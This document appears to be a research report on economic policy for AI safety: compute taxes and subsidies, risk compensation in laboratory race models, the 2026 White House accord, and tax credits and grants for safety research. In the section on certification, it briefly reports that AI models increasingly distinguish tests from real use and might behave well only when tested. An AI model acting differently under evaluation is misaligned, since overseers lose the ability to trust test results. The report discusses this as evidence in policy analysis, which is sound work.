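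A government can increase the risk of disaster by helping whichever firm cares more about safety. Suppose one firm correctly believes that safety is difficult and the other thinks it is easy. If only the winner can cause a disaster, helping the cautious firm is safer when the other firm is wildly overconfident, but helping the overconfident firm can be safer when it is only a little overconfident. The result that helping the cautious firm is safer also fails if any firm can cause a disaster.

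Firms can also differ in how bad they think a disaster would be. In many such cases, it is better to subsidise the firm that worries less. A discount for the more cautious firm leads its rival to take more risks to catch up, whereas a discount for the less cautious firm lets that firm race less hard, and the cautious one doesn't abandon safety to compete. The model doesn't cover firms that care only about safety, since every firm in it also wants to win.

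### Making only safety compute cheaper

All of these discounts cover performance compute as well as safety compute, because the government in the model cannot tell how firms use what they buy. Real subsidies can work similarly. For example, a Shenzhen programme worth 500 million yuan a year covers up to half of companies' compute costs, according to *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026). A laboratory can use the same chips for safety or performance. Gan quotes Anthropic describing its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it directs among research, model development and customers.

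Suppose the government could observe safety compute and pay for half of it. Each firm could buy twice as much for the same money, which would raise its odds by 41 percent with α at 0.5 if nothing else changed. The discount therefore has the same effect as a 41 percent increase in A, the firm's productivity in safety.

The table extends the earlier two-firm example, in which the chance of disaster starts at 19 percent. The subsidies go to both firms.

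| Policy | Chance of disaster, θ = 0.5 | Chance of disaster, θ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No policy | 19.0% | 19.0% |
| Tax that doubles the price of all compute | 21.1% | 17.5% |
| Subsidy that halves the price of all compute | 17.1% | 20.6% |
| Subsidy that halves the price of safety compute | 15.4% | 16.0% |

The safety subsidy reduces the risk in both cases and does better than either policy that changes the price of all compute. But firms respond by spending less of their own money on safety and buying 7 to 11 percent more performance compute, so their odds rise by 22 to 27 percent instead of 41 percent.

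The table also shows that when θ is 1.5 and firms can mislabel their work to claim the safety subsidy for all their compute, the chance of disaster rises to 20.6 percent instead of falling to 16.0. As quevivasbien concludes, changing compute prices alone is not an especially promising way to improve safety, and a discount for developers that pass a safety audit would probably work much better. Officials would still have to judge how safe each system is, but they would not need to trace what every hour of compute was used for.

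### When firms use safer technology to take more risk

Risk compensation is the tendency to take more risk when an activity becomes safer. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* describes a model of it by Robert Trager and colleagues, in which a safety breakthrough reaches every company. The breakthrough makes AI systems safer at a given level of performance, but companies may respond by building more powerful systems to beat their rivals, and this competition can cancel the whole benefit.

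In an invented example, a company can release either a modest system worth 50 to it, with a 2 percent risk of disaster, or a powerful one worth 80, with a 50 percent risk. It gets nothing if there is a disaster. The modest system has an expected value of 49 and the powerful one 40, so the company releases the modest system.

A breakthrough then halves both risks. The expected values become 49.5 and 60, so the company switches to the powerful system, and the chance of disaster rises from 2 to 25 percent. To bring the risk back to 2 percent, researchers would have to make the powerful system 25 times safer than it was originally. If no stronger system is available, any safety improvement after the switch reduces the risk.

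Modeling Cooperation reports the same pattern in the model by Trager and colleagues. If a company already builds the most powerful systems it can, it cannot respond to safer technology by taking more risk. Companies that hold back because of the danger can, so small safety improvements may achieve little. A safety improvement can even increase total risk in the model, but only under restrictive assumptions that Modeling Cooperation considers highly unlikely to apply in practice.

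*Safety Not Guaranteed*, which studies a race between states, similarly concludes that when competitors aren't deploying the riskiest technologies, risk compensation will weaken or reverse the effect of making those technologies safer.

Welfare can rise even when risk does, because the more powerful system is also worth more. In the example, the breakthrough raises the company's expected gain from 49 to 60 but adds 23 percentage points to the risk of disaster. If outsiders would lose 20 in a disaster, society gains about 6 overall, but if they would lose 100, society loses 12. Society breaks even when outsiders would lose about 48.

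A charge for risk would prevent the loss. If the company had to pay 100 for a disaster, it would still release the modest system, and the breakthrough would raise welfare from 47 to 48.5. This is another reason to combine a safety subsidy with a charge for risk.

### Penalising unsafe developers and rewarding safe ones

Policies can also depend on how safely a developer behaves. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) compares penalties and rewards in a race where each developer either takes precautions or skips them. Skipping them makes a developer faster but risks a disaster in which it loses everything.

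Suppose that skipping precautions makes development 1.5 times as fast. If both developers do this, they earn the prize 1.5 times as quickly but keep it only if there is no disaster. They are better off taking precautions if 1.5 times the chance of avoiding disaster is less than one, which means the risk of disaster is above 33 percent.

A careful developer loses to a careless one, so developers have a strong incentive to skip precautions. In the model, developers tend to copy whoever does best, and taking precautions spreads only if the risk exceeds 78 percent. Between 33 and 78 percent, developers skip precautions even though they would all be better off taking more.

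Careful developers can penalise careless ones by reporting misconduct or refusing to share knowledge, which slows them down. They can reward other careful developers by sharing knowledge or staff. Either action slows the developer that takes it.

Penalties generally reduce unsafe behaviour more than rewards do, and they can work even if they slow the careful developer as much as the careless one. But when penalties slow the careless developer a lot and the careful one only a little, they also discourage fast development in cases where the risk is below 33 percent and the speed is worth it. Rewards avoid this problem, but they help only if they speed up the recipient by more than they slow the giver. Han and colleagues therefore favour rewards when the risk is unknown and penalties when there is good evidence that it is high.

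*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) proposes a compromise in which developers choose whether to promise to take precautions, and only those that break the promise face penalties. Developers of low-risk technology can decline to promise and continue at full speed, and careful developers can more easily identify reckless ones.

These results support making payments depend on safety, but they don't directly measure the effects of government taxes and subsidies, because developers in the model impose the incentives on each other. The argument about excessive penalties is also weaker for catastrophes, because only the careless developer loses from a disaster in the model by Han and colleagues. If outsiders suffered too, precautions would be worthwhile at risks below 33 percent, and penalties would be less likely to be excessive.

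### Entry, exit and welfare

Jensen and colleagues used a computer to search for equilibria, in which no firm can do better by changing only its own plans. The equations are too complicated to solve in general, so the researchers accept a claim if it holds for every set of values they test. The claims are therefore fairly reliable for ordinary cases, but they could fail for untested values.

The number of firms in the model is fixed, but in practice a compute tax might drive out weaker firms, and a subsidy available to everyone might attract new ones. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that risk increases with the number of competitors. If that holds here, a tax could reduce risk even when θ is below α/β, and a compute subsidy could be more dangerous than Jensen and colleagues suggest.

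Firms also make all their decisions at once, so the model cannot show whether a tax gives society more time to prepare. A model would have to follow the race over time to show how quickly capability advances and how safety work affects the probability of catastrophe along the way.

Jensen and colleagues measure the probability of a safe outcome, not welfare, so their results don't show how much of the best achievable welfare a subsidy recovers. In the worked example with θ at 1.5, doubling the compute price reduces the chance of disaster by 1.5 percentage points but lowers each firm's performance by 27 percent. If the benefit to society is proportional to performance, and savings on compute are ignored, the tax is worthwhile only if the harm from a disaster would be at least 14 times the value of the original system. A global catastrophe could easily do that much harm, but most everyday failures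 would not.

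## More safety work in a model of three racing laboratories

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three racing laboratories over time to estimate how much of the benefit of safety work is lost to risk compensation. In the model, raising every laboratory's share of compute for safety from 5 to 25 percent achieves about 31 percent of the risk reduction that a common rule on capability research would.

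### How the model works

The race begins when AI systems can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when they surpass human scientists in every field. Each laboratory initially uses 50 percent of its compute for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and the rest to serve customers, the same split as the single laboratory in Gan's earlier model. With this split, the race takes 18 months.

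Slowing down delays a laboratory less than proportionally, because its compute doubles every six months whatever it does. If it halves its research share, it finishes in 22.1 months instead of 18.

Running a powerful system carries some risk every month, and training a more powerful one adds a risk that does not depend on how long the training takes. Safety knowledge reduces both. At the starting safety share, a year of learning cuts the risk at every later stage by about 64 percent. A slower laboratory therefore reaches each stage with more knowledge, but it also spends more months exposed to the risk of running the systems it already has.

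Gan adds these risks up to get a cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). In the main scenario H is 1.39, which gives a probability of 75 percent. As in the earlier model, this figure is an assumption. It comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios of AI development, and reflects that group's judgement. Gan also runs a case with 25 percent and notes that median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are only 5 to 10 percent.

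### Why the laboratories go so fast

Each laboratory that survives the race keeps a basic stake, and one of them also wins a commercial prize worth three times that stake. A laboratory that finishes a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning the prize, compared with 33 percent if all three finish together. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the payoffs of all three, so a laboratory that speeds up bears only a third of the expected loss to the industry.

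When all three put half their compute into research, a laboratory that finishes one month earlier

- gains 0.25 percent of its expected payoff because the money comes sooner;
- gains 2.5 percent because its odds of winning improve;
- loses 2.75 percent because a catastrophe is more likely.

The gains and the loss balance, so no laboratory wants to change its speed. But the two rivals also lose 2.75 percent each from the higher risk, and their combined odds fall by as much as the one laboratory's odds improve.

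A common rule would set one research share for all three laboratories to maximise their joint payoff. One of them wins the prize however long the race takes, so the industry gains only the 0.25 percent from finishing a month sooner. The best rule cuts research to 0.06 percent of compute, lengthens the race to 69 months and lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 5.8 percent. In the 25 percent case, the best rule sets research at 0.72 percent of compute and lowers the probability to 3.8 percent.

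The model cannot show that the prize makes real laboratories race, because Gan chose how strongly the prize rewards speed so that the laboratories would pick a research share of 50 percent. If the prize no longer depended on speed, risk would fall to 12 percent, closing 91 percent of the gap between racing and the rule. But if each laboratory already took full account of the danger from its own research, the prize would explain only 39 percent of the gap.

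### More safety research, faster racing

Gan tests two improvements in safety. One raises the share of compute that every laboratory gives to safety research, and the other makes the same research more productive. The table's column for unchanged research shows the risk if laboratories kept capability research at 50 percent. For the higher safety shares, the figures in that column are calculations from Gan's equations, not published results.

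| Change in safety | Research share when racing | Risk with research unchanged | Risk when racing | Risk under a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (5 percent safety share) | 50% | 75% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10 percent safety share | 58.9% | 65% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25 percent safety share | 75% | 46% | 53.6% | 4.1% |
| Safety research 1.25 times as productive | 61.3% | 63.0% | 66.1% | 4.9% |
| 1.5 times as productive | 78.1% | 51.1% | 59.1% | 4.3% |
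| Twice as productive | 95% | 31.6% | 44.0% | 3.5% |

With a safety share of 25 percent, risk falls by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 69.2 points under the common rule. Risk would have fallen by 29 points if the laboratories had not sped up, so faster racing cancels about a quarter of the reduction. When safety research becomes more productive, faster racing cancels between 26 and 34 percent of the reduction.

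The laboratories speed up because, with more safety knowledge, a month of delay removes less danger, while the advantage of arriving first stays the same. This rebound comes from competition, not from a lower price or greater demand. It is only partial, because every improvement in the table still reduces risk.

The rebound could have been larger if the laboratories had more compute to move. At a safety share of 25 percent, they put the remaining 75 percent of their compute into capability research and leave none for customers. They also run out of compute to move when safety research is twice as productive. This behaviour is unrealistic because the model leaves out what customers pay. A laboratory that depends on customer revenue would probably take less compute from customers, so the rebound would be smaller.

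Making safety research more productive can also slow the race if productivity starts low enough. When safety research is only three-quarters as productive as in the main scenario, the laboratories learn too little from a month of delay to make waiting worthwhile. They put 95 percent of their compute into capability research, and the risk is 89 percent. Restoring full productivity lowers that share to 50 percent and the risk to 75 percent. At a fixed speed, the same improvement would reduce the risk by 11 points instead of 14, so in this range racing adds to the benefit.

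All of these tests use the 75 percent scenario. The closest evidence for the lower-risk scenario comes from Gan's model of a single laboratory, where safety research at customers' expense cuts risk from 25 to 14 percent. That reduction is about half of what the common rule achieves in the same scenario. In the higher-risk scenario the share is about a third, so safety work may do relatively better when the initial risk is smaller. These figures include no rebound, because a single laboratory has no rivals to race.

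### A charge on speed

A government could instead impose a charge that makes early arrival less profitable. Gan does not calculate this charge, but its size follows from the balance of gains and losses described above.

At the pace of the common rule, finishing a month earlier would still gain a laboratory 2.75 percent of its expected payoff, of which 0.25 comes from earlier payment and 2.5 from better odds. The added danger would cost it much less than before. Under the rule, the joint loss from all three finishing a month earlier is 0.25 percent, and one laboratory acting alone adds a third of that danger, or 0.083 percent. To remove the temptation, the charge has to make up the difference:

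2.75 − 0.083 = about 2.7 percent of expected payoff per month.

In symbols, with N laboratories, a monthly discount rate r, a prize that makes up a share π of the industry's total value, and odds that rise by a factor of e^κ for each month of head start, the charge is

(N − 1)(r + κπ)/N = 2 × (0.25% + 3.75%)/3 = 2.7%.

A laboratory that still finished in 18 months would be 51 months ahead of the common-rule date. A charge that compounded monthly would take about three-quarters of that laboratory's expected payoff. The charge should stop at the common-rule date, because otherwise a laboratory could keep lowering its bill by waiting and might gain by never finishing.

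This calculation shows only that the common pace can be stable under the charge. It doesn't rule out other equilibria, such as one in which the laboratories choose different speeds.

The charge works like a Pigouvian price based only on the harm to rival laboratories. For each month of earlier arrival, the two rivals together lose an amount equal to 2.5 percent of the laboratory's payoff through worse odds and about 0.17 percent through added danger. Harm to everybody else would justify a higher charge, though benefits to customers from earlier progress would justify a lower one.

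The charge also depends on the scenario. In the 25 percent case, a weaker reward for speed is enough to explain the same race, and the charge falls to about 0.5 percent per month. To set the charge, officials would have to estimate how much early arrival is worth to a laboratory and find a way to test whether the laboratory had arrived.

Laboratories could also remove the advantage of arriving first by publishing their capability findings. Gan shows that if all of them did so immediately, none could get ahead, and they would slow to the common-rule pace without a charge. Delaying publication or keeping some research private restores part of the advantage. Publishing would also help foreign rivals, which the model leaves out.

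*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes a voluntary scheme that would use part of the surplus from the race to speed up safety learning. In Gan's model, faster learning would lower the risk but would not remove the reward for arriving first, so the laboratories would race faster and undo some of the benefit unless the payments also rewarded delay.

### Why the 31 percent is not a recovered share of welfare

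The 31 percent compares two reductions in the probability of catastrophe, not two gains in welfare. The model also imposes the higher safety share, whereas a subsidy would have to persuade laboratories to adopt it. They might use the money to replace their own safety spending, as firms partly do in Jensen and colleagues' model of compute prices. Gan cannot test this response because the model has to fix the safety share. Its laboratories earn nothing from customers, so they would willingly move customers' compute into safety if they could. The 31 percent therefore applies to a subsidy that raises safety research fivefold, and the model does not estimate how much public money that would take.

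The common rule is not a first-best policy either, because it maximises the laboratories' joint payoff, which excludes the services customers receive and the losses a catastrophe would cause outside the industry. Including those losses would favour more caution, but including the benefits of better AI would favour more speed, particularly since the rule leaves less than a thousandth of compute for capability research.

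By a rough calculation, the racing laboratories can expect a joint payoff worth 24 percent of what they would get by finishing immediately and safely. This rises to 45 percent with the higher safety share and 79 percent under the common rule. By this measure, extra safety research recovers a little under 40 percent of the rule's gain. The share is higher than 31 percent because the rule delays the payoff by more than four years, while the race with more safety research finishes in about 16 months.

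A less demanding rule changes the comparison much more. If no government would accept a delay of over four years, and the rule can postpone arrival by at most 12 months, it can reduce risk only to 47 percent. Extra safety research then achieves about three-quarters of the rule's reduction. Safety work is therefore fairly strong compared with a one-year delay, though it looks weak compared with an almost complete halt in capability research.

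### Where other models of the race agree

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find a link between the number of competitors and the risk, which supports the basic mechanism. They split a fixed pool of resources among the firms, but Gan finds a similar effect when each laboratory keeps its own compute as others join. Two racing laboratories put 11 percent of their compute into research and face a 53 percent risk of catastrophe, while four put in 95 percent and face an 81 percent risk. Going from three laboratories to two reduces risk about as much as raising all three laboratories' safety shares to 25 percent.

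The models differ more on whether one careful laboratory can slow the rest. UChicago Harris (2026), describing the work of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, reports that rivals should slow down when one firm credibly commits to more caution, and that a publicly funded safety project could have the same effect. In Gan's main scenario, rivals do not respond to a small slowdown by one laboratory. If that laboratory slows to the common-rule pace, the other two cut their research only from 50 to 35 percent, and risk falls to 57 percent. This achieves 27 percent of what the rule does when it binds all three, slightly less than extra safety research achieves.

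*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents the clearest challenge to the rebound. In its model, two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. There is no danger as long as the leading system stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that threshold, a disaster can end both firms' profits. The firms can race forever or pace themselves by keeping level with safety research.

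In the simplest version, the monthly hazard is the same at any distance beyond the threshold. Let g be the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the fastest possible development, α the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability, and β the rate at which it falls with its rival's. Then

- racing forever is an equilibrium if the hazard is at most (1 − g)α;
- pacing is an equilibrium if the hazard is at least (1 − g)(α − β).

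Suppose α is 2, β is 1, g is 0.5 and the hazard is 0.9. The limits are then 1 and 0.5, so racing and pacing are both equilibria. If faster safety progress raises g to 0.6, the limits fall to 0.8 and 0.4, and pacing is still an equilibrium but racing is not. Faster safety progress makes the firms more careful here, the opposite of what usually happens in Gan's model. If safety work instead halves the hazard to 0.45 and leaves g at 0.5, racing is still an equilibrium but pacing is not.

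The effect of safety work therefore depends on what it changes. If it lets developers build stronger systems without added danger, a firm that keeps level with safety research can move faster and so loses less by holding back. But techniques that only make it less dangerous to go beyond the threshold make racing more attractive. Gan's model has no safe speed, so safety knowledge always works by lowering the danger of whatever the laboratories do.

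Even very fast safety progress may not prevent a race. Fudenberg and Koh find that when the hazard rises in proportion to the distance beyond the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium however close safety progress comes to the maximum speed of development. Each firm may race simply because it expects the other to. A subsidy that speeds up safety research would then have to be combined with something else, such as an agreement, to move the firms to the better outcome.

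Agreements are easier to sustain when firms can see what their rivals are developing. If a firm can hide a new system until release, it can build a lead before anyone reacts, so Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators who monitor internal research could help. Their earlier paper *Racing to Ruin* (2026) studies firms that cannot restart once they stop. It finds that more transparency can backfire when firms only partly trust each other, because faster detection can tempt each one to wait for proof that its rival has stopped. Very fast detection removes this problem.

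### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Nvidia, Anthropic, xAI, Google and Meta joined in September 2026, increases safety oversight without limiting speed. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Each company also agreed to have an internal team check whether its controls work. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord sets no penalties, though its text allows that governments may later write the steps into law.

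Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race in the model, because each laboratory gains as much as before from arriving first. The audits could still reduce risk if they led companies to do more safety research or made that research more productive. The table gives a rough idea of how large that reduction could be. Even if the audits raised every laboratory's safety share to 25 percent, which the accord does not require, the risk in the main scenario would be 53.6 percent.

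The model leaves out other ways audits might help, such as stopping the release of a dangerous system. Evaluators could also make an agreement on speed easier to enforce by reporting what companies are developing, as Fudenberg and Koh suggest, but the accord does not require companies to publish audit results. Making the accord's four layers of oversight legally binding would not change the incentive to race either, unless the law also limited capability research or charged for speed.

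## Tax credits and grants for AI safety research

Gan's model estimates what a fivefold increase in safety research might achieve, but does not cover how a government would bring it about. A government could offer tax credits, which refund part of what companies spend on research they choose themselves, or grants, which pay for projects that officials choose. Tax credits for AI safety are still proposals, while some governments already award grants on a small scale.

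### A 25 percent credit

In March 2025 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation began pressing Republicans to include a safety credit in that year's budget package, according to Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025). Under the terms in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentive*, a developer could claim 25 percent of its spending on qualifying research if it

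- spends more on that research than it did the year before;
- publishes its findings, except for details that would endanger security;
- maintains a public policy for managing risks as its systems become more capable.

The leading companies would have to do little to meet the last condition, since Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated such policies in 2025. The qualifying research covers eight areas, including protection against attacks, alignment with human values, data privacy and collaboration between people and AI. The credit would expire after ten years.

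The proposed 25 percent tax credit may be worth much less than 25 percent of a company's qualifying research spending. Haykel's *AI Security Tax Incentives* gives the example of an invented company that earns $1 billion and spends $40 million on qualifying research. A quarter of that spending is $10 million, which the company exempts from tax instead of subtracting from its tax bill. At the federal corporate tax rate of 21 percent, this saves only $2.1 million, about 5 percent of the research spending. A company that makes a loss would save nothing, so Haykel suggests that such companies could receive the credit as a payment or sell it.

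The rule that spending must rise each year also has odd effects. Suppose the company spent $39 million last year and spends $40 million this year. If the credit applies to all its qualifying spending, as in Haykel's example, the government pays $10 million for an increase of $1 million. A company that spends $40 million every year gets nothing. If it alternated between $20 million and $60 million, it would spend the same amount on average and collect $15 million every second year.

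Paying only for the increase would create a different problem. An extra dollar of research this year would earn 25 cents but also raise next year's baseline, reducing next year's credit by 25 cents. The company would gain only a year's interest on 25 cents, or about one cent. A fixed baseline, such as average spending before the credit began, would avoid both problems but would become outdated as the industry grew.

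Congress left the safety credit out of the budget package, which became the One Big Beautiful Bill Act.

### Credits for buyers and penalties for unsafe developers

*Tax Levers For A Safer AI Future*, a 2025 paper by the legal scholars Eyal and Arbel, proposes a broader scheme that combines a research credit with tax credits for people and businesses that buy safe AI products. Developers that break safety standards would pay rising penalties, which would fund public safety research. Narotzki, a tax scholar who reviewed the draft, says the penalties are modelled on Pigouvian taxes. The penalties would give developers a reason to use safety techniques, which a research credit alone does not. But Narotzki notes that AI safety has no widely accepted measures and that tax officials may lack the expertise to judge companies' claims.

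Eyal-Cohen and Arbel published a later version in 2026 as *Racing to Safety*. It keeps the credits for research and for buyers, and would fund public safety work by taking back tax benefits from unsafe developers. Taking back benefits would be a weak deterrent on its own, because a developer that had received $10 million could lose only $10 million, however much harm its system did, and one that had never claimed the credit would lose nothing.

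Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, argues for relying on rewards while mandates have little political support, and suggests a credit for businesses that buy AI services with a safety certificate, worth perhaps 10 percent of the price of each token. Foreign developers who wanted American customers would also have a reason to qualify. However, much of the money could go to purchases that businesses would have made anyway, as with the electric car credits. If certified systems already had 80 percent of a $100 billion market, the credit would cost $8 billion a year even if it changed no purchases. It would also make AI cheaper and so increase its use.

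Certification may be unreliable. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for AI models to distinguish tests from real use, so a model might behave well only during tests.

Arbel also proposes priority in government purchasing for safer developers, patents that require inventors to license safety techniques at modest rates, and a presidential safety medal. Arbel cites a federal programme as evidence that recognition works. Participating workplaces have about half the usual injury rate for their industries, but the programme recognises workplaces that meet its standards, so many may have been safer to begin with.

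### What governments fund now

Companies can already claim an American tax credit for research in general. It is worth up to 20 percent of spending above a base amount, or 14 percent under a simplified method, according to Compute Law Blog's *Research and development tax rules for AI companies*. Since 2025 companies have also been able to deduct domestic research costs immediately. These tax breaks lower the cost of both capability and safety research, so a new safety credit would have to come on top of them to shift the balance toward safety.

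Bloomberg Government's *AI Reshapes Software R&D Tax Credits, Eligibility Landscape* explains that research must aim to improve the function, performance, reliability or quality of a product or process to qualify for the general credit. Work on everyday reliability may therefore qualify already, while research on a danger that doesn't affect a product might not. Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI’s Call for Modernized R&D Credit Rule Makes Perfect Sense* supports letting more rented computing count towards the credit. This change would make research compute cheaper for every purpose. In Jensen and colleagues' model, cheaper compute increases the risk of disaster if safety becomes much harder as performance improves.

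No bill introduced in 2026 appears to offer a tax credit for AI safety research. The AI Workforce Training Act would instead refund 30 percent of what employers spend on AI training, up to $2,500 per employee, according to *Tech bills of the week*. Another bill, listed by the American Action Forum, includes a 50 percent credit for training employees in cybersecurity.

Other bills would offer prizes. The AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026 would have the National Science Foundation award prizes of at least $1 million (Office of Senator Cory Booker, *Bipartisan AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026*). AI safety is one of many possible topics, alongside health and energy (PRIA, *AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026*). Senators introduced their version on 9 February 2026 (FYI, *AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026*). Another bill combines prizes with testing facilities and voluntary standards (Congress.wiki, *Future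 of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*).

The United States also funds safety work directly. Its standards agency, NIST, received $55 million for AI in the 2026 budget, including $10 million for a centre that works on AI standards (Almeida, *NIST Secures $55 Million for AI Standards and Safety Research*, 2026). In June 2026, a House committee advanced a bill to write the centre into law and authorise its funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026).

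The UK AI Security Institute runs a larger grant programme, the Alignment Project, with other governments, companies and charities. It awarded about £27 million to 60 projects in its first round. The institute reports that £5.6 million of the available money came from OpenAI. Grants typically range from £50,000 to £1 million, according to *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*. A project must help stop AI systems from taking dangerous actions or help design systems that don't attempt them. Universities qualify if their own country's research agency can fund them, and applicants may be new to the field, according to the institute's *The Alignment Project*. The institute planned to reopen applications in summer 2026.

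A separate programme, which studies the effects of AI on systems such as healthcare and energy, awarded 20 grants of up to £200,000 each, or about £4 million in total (Cummings, 2026, *UK AI Security Institute Awards £4M Across 20 Systemic Safety Projects*). Private support can be larger. In October 2026 Nvidia pledged computing worth $250 million over five years to UK safety researchers, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026).

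### How much research a dollar buys

The effect of a credit depends on how strongly companies respond to the lower cost of research. Suppose a company would spend $40 million on safety research without a credit, and the government refunds 25 percent of all the company's spending on that research. The table shows the result for three price elasticities, where an elasticity of 1 means that a 1 percent fall in the net cost of research raises the amount of research by about 1 percent.

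| Elasticity | Research with the credit | Cost to the government | Extra research per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $46.2 million | $11.5 million | $0.54 |
| 1 | $53.3 million | $13.3 million | $1.00 |
| 2 | $71.1 million | $17.8 million | $1.75 |

In a 2000 review of general research credits, the economists Bronwyn Hall and John Van Reenen concluded that a dollar of credit produces about a dollar of extra research. That matches the middle row, where safety research grows by a third. If the laboratories in Gan's model responded similarly, their safety share would rise from 5 to less than 7 percent of compute. Raising it to 25 percent would take a credit of 80 percent, compared with 55 percent at an elasticity of 2 and 96 percent at an elasticity of 0.5.

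A tax credit could increase safety research less than other research because companies earn less from safety work. Suppose two projects each cost $10 million. One makes a chatbot more reliable and would earn the company $8 million. The other reduces the risk of a catastrophe and would earn it $2 million. A 25 percent credit lowers the cost of each to $7.5 million, so the company would do only the first, even if the second would do far more good. A grant could pay for the second project.

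Arbel is more optimistic because AI companies already have plenty of money, and a credit only has to change how they use some of it. The precedent is the tax credit for rare-disease research that the Orphan Drug Act created in 1983. Regulators approved hundreds of drugs for rare diseases in the following decades. But the same law gave successful companies seven years of exclusive sales, so the credit was only part of the incentive. Drug companies also had a product to sell at the end, and research on catastrophic risk may not produce one.

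### Relabelling ordinary work

Some of the extra research that companies report may be other spending they have relabelled. Zhao Chen and colleagues (2021) studied a Chinese policy that gave large tax cuts to companies whose research spending passed a threshold, and estimated that 24 percent of the reported research was relabelled. If a dollar of tax credit produces a dollar of reported safety research and the same share is relabelled, the dollar buys only 76 cents of real research.

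Relabelling could be a bigger problem for a safety credit because safety budgets are small relative to capability budgets. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel put spending on capability at tens to hundreds of times spending on safety. If the ratio is 50 to one, relabelling 2 percent of capability research as safety research would double the safety research a company reports.

Arbel replies that companies already have strong reasons to invest in capability, so an elaborate scheme to divert a modest safety subsidy would be irrational and could damage their reputations. But a company can relabel research without diverting anything, by continuing work it had already planned and describing it as safety research on its tax return. Whether this is worth doing depends mainly on the cost of the paperwork and the chance that an auditor objects.

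The publication rule in the American proposal would help, because outside researchers could see what the government had paid for. It would help less where companies withheld results for security reasons. Grants are harder to abuse in this way, since officials approve each project in advance. In one UK AI Security Institute programme, grant holders receive monthly payments in arrears and must report progress against milestones.

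### Whether there are enough researchers

Funding adds little research in the short run if laboratories use it to compete for the same few experts. The Alignment Project offers some evidence on how scarce these experts are. It received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60.

If the other 41 shortlisted projects were almost as good, the programme could have expanded by about two-thirds without an obvious fall in quality. At the average grant of £450,000, that would have cost £18 million. A much larger programme would have had to fund applications that the institute rejected at the first stage, or attract new applicants. Judging by these numbers, safety research could probably absorb tens of millions of pounds quickly, but they are not evidence that it could absorb billions.

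### Whether developers use the results

A safety technique reduces harm only if developers use it. In Popp's climate model, a research subsidy alone recovered 11 percent of the best achievable gain because few people adopted the inventions. Funding the strong safety technique in the earlier example recovered 98 percent, but only because the government also paid for its use. If developers with only half of the compute adopted the technique, the share would fall to 49 percent.

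Car seat belts, Arbel's main example of successful safety leadership, also show that adoption can be slow even when an effective design is free. Ford sold seat belts as a $9 option in 1956, but the option did not help the company compete. Volvo made the three-point belt standard in 1959 and let other manufacturers use the design for free. Federal law required seat belts in new American cars from 1968, and wearing them became normal only decades later.

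AI companies can also neglect safety measures they already have. Americans for Responsible Innovation notes that OpenAI's staff reportedly rushed safety tests before the 2024 launch of GPT-4o. It adds that a later internal analysis found the model exceeded the company's limit for harmful persuasion. A subsidy for inventing better tests would not have given the company more time to run them.

In 2023, OpenAI also promised 20 percent of its computing power to a team studying severe risks. According to Arbel, the team received only 1 to 2 percent, and the company disbanded it within a year. A credit would have lowered the cost of keeping the promise, but the gains from moving faster may be much larger than the credit. In Gan's main scenario, finishing a month earlier is worth 2.75 percent of a laboratory's expected payoff, before counting the added danger. For a laboratory that expects $100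 billion, that is $2.75 billion, or 275 times the $10 million credit in Haykel's example.

### Safety work that makes AI more capable or easier to sell

Developers adopt safety techniques most readily when the techniques also improve their products. An early example is training on human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to produce answers that people prefer. Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2022 that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of a model more than 100 times larger. The method made models follow instructions more reliably and helped make them useful enough to sell.

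According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Without the safeguards, some of those companies might have delayed the release. Bengio and colleagues also find that malfunctions and misuse can reduce trust in AI and slow its adoption, so preventing them can expand the market.

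Arbel cites studies in which scores on many safety tests rise with a model's general capability. A government that paid for higher scores might therefore end up paying for more powerful models, which makes it hard to reward safety by results.

Capability gains can benefit society by giving users better AI, but they can also bring dangerous systems closer, and a research credit gives companies no reason to take that harm into account. The American proposal makes this problem more likely by treating all eight research areas alike. A company could claim the credit for improving collaboration between people and AI, which is close to ordinary product development, without doing any extra work on catastrophic risk.

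### When a provider and its customers share the work

In Tsoy's model of everyday errors, published in October 2026, a language model provider first chooses how much safety training to do, then bargains over fees with each of several competing businesses. Each business can add training of its own before it decides how much to produce. Its cost per unit of output is

a + b ÷ (own safety data + (provider's safety data)^ρ)^β

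Here a is the cost with a perfectly trained model and b is the extra cost of imperfect training. The exponent β measures how quickly more data reduces errors. The exponent ρ is less than one because the provider's data suits each business less well than the business's own data.

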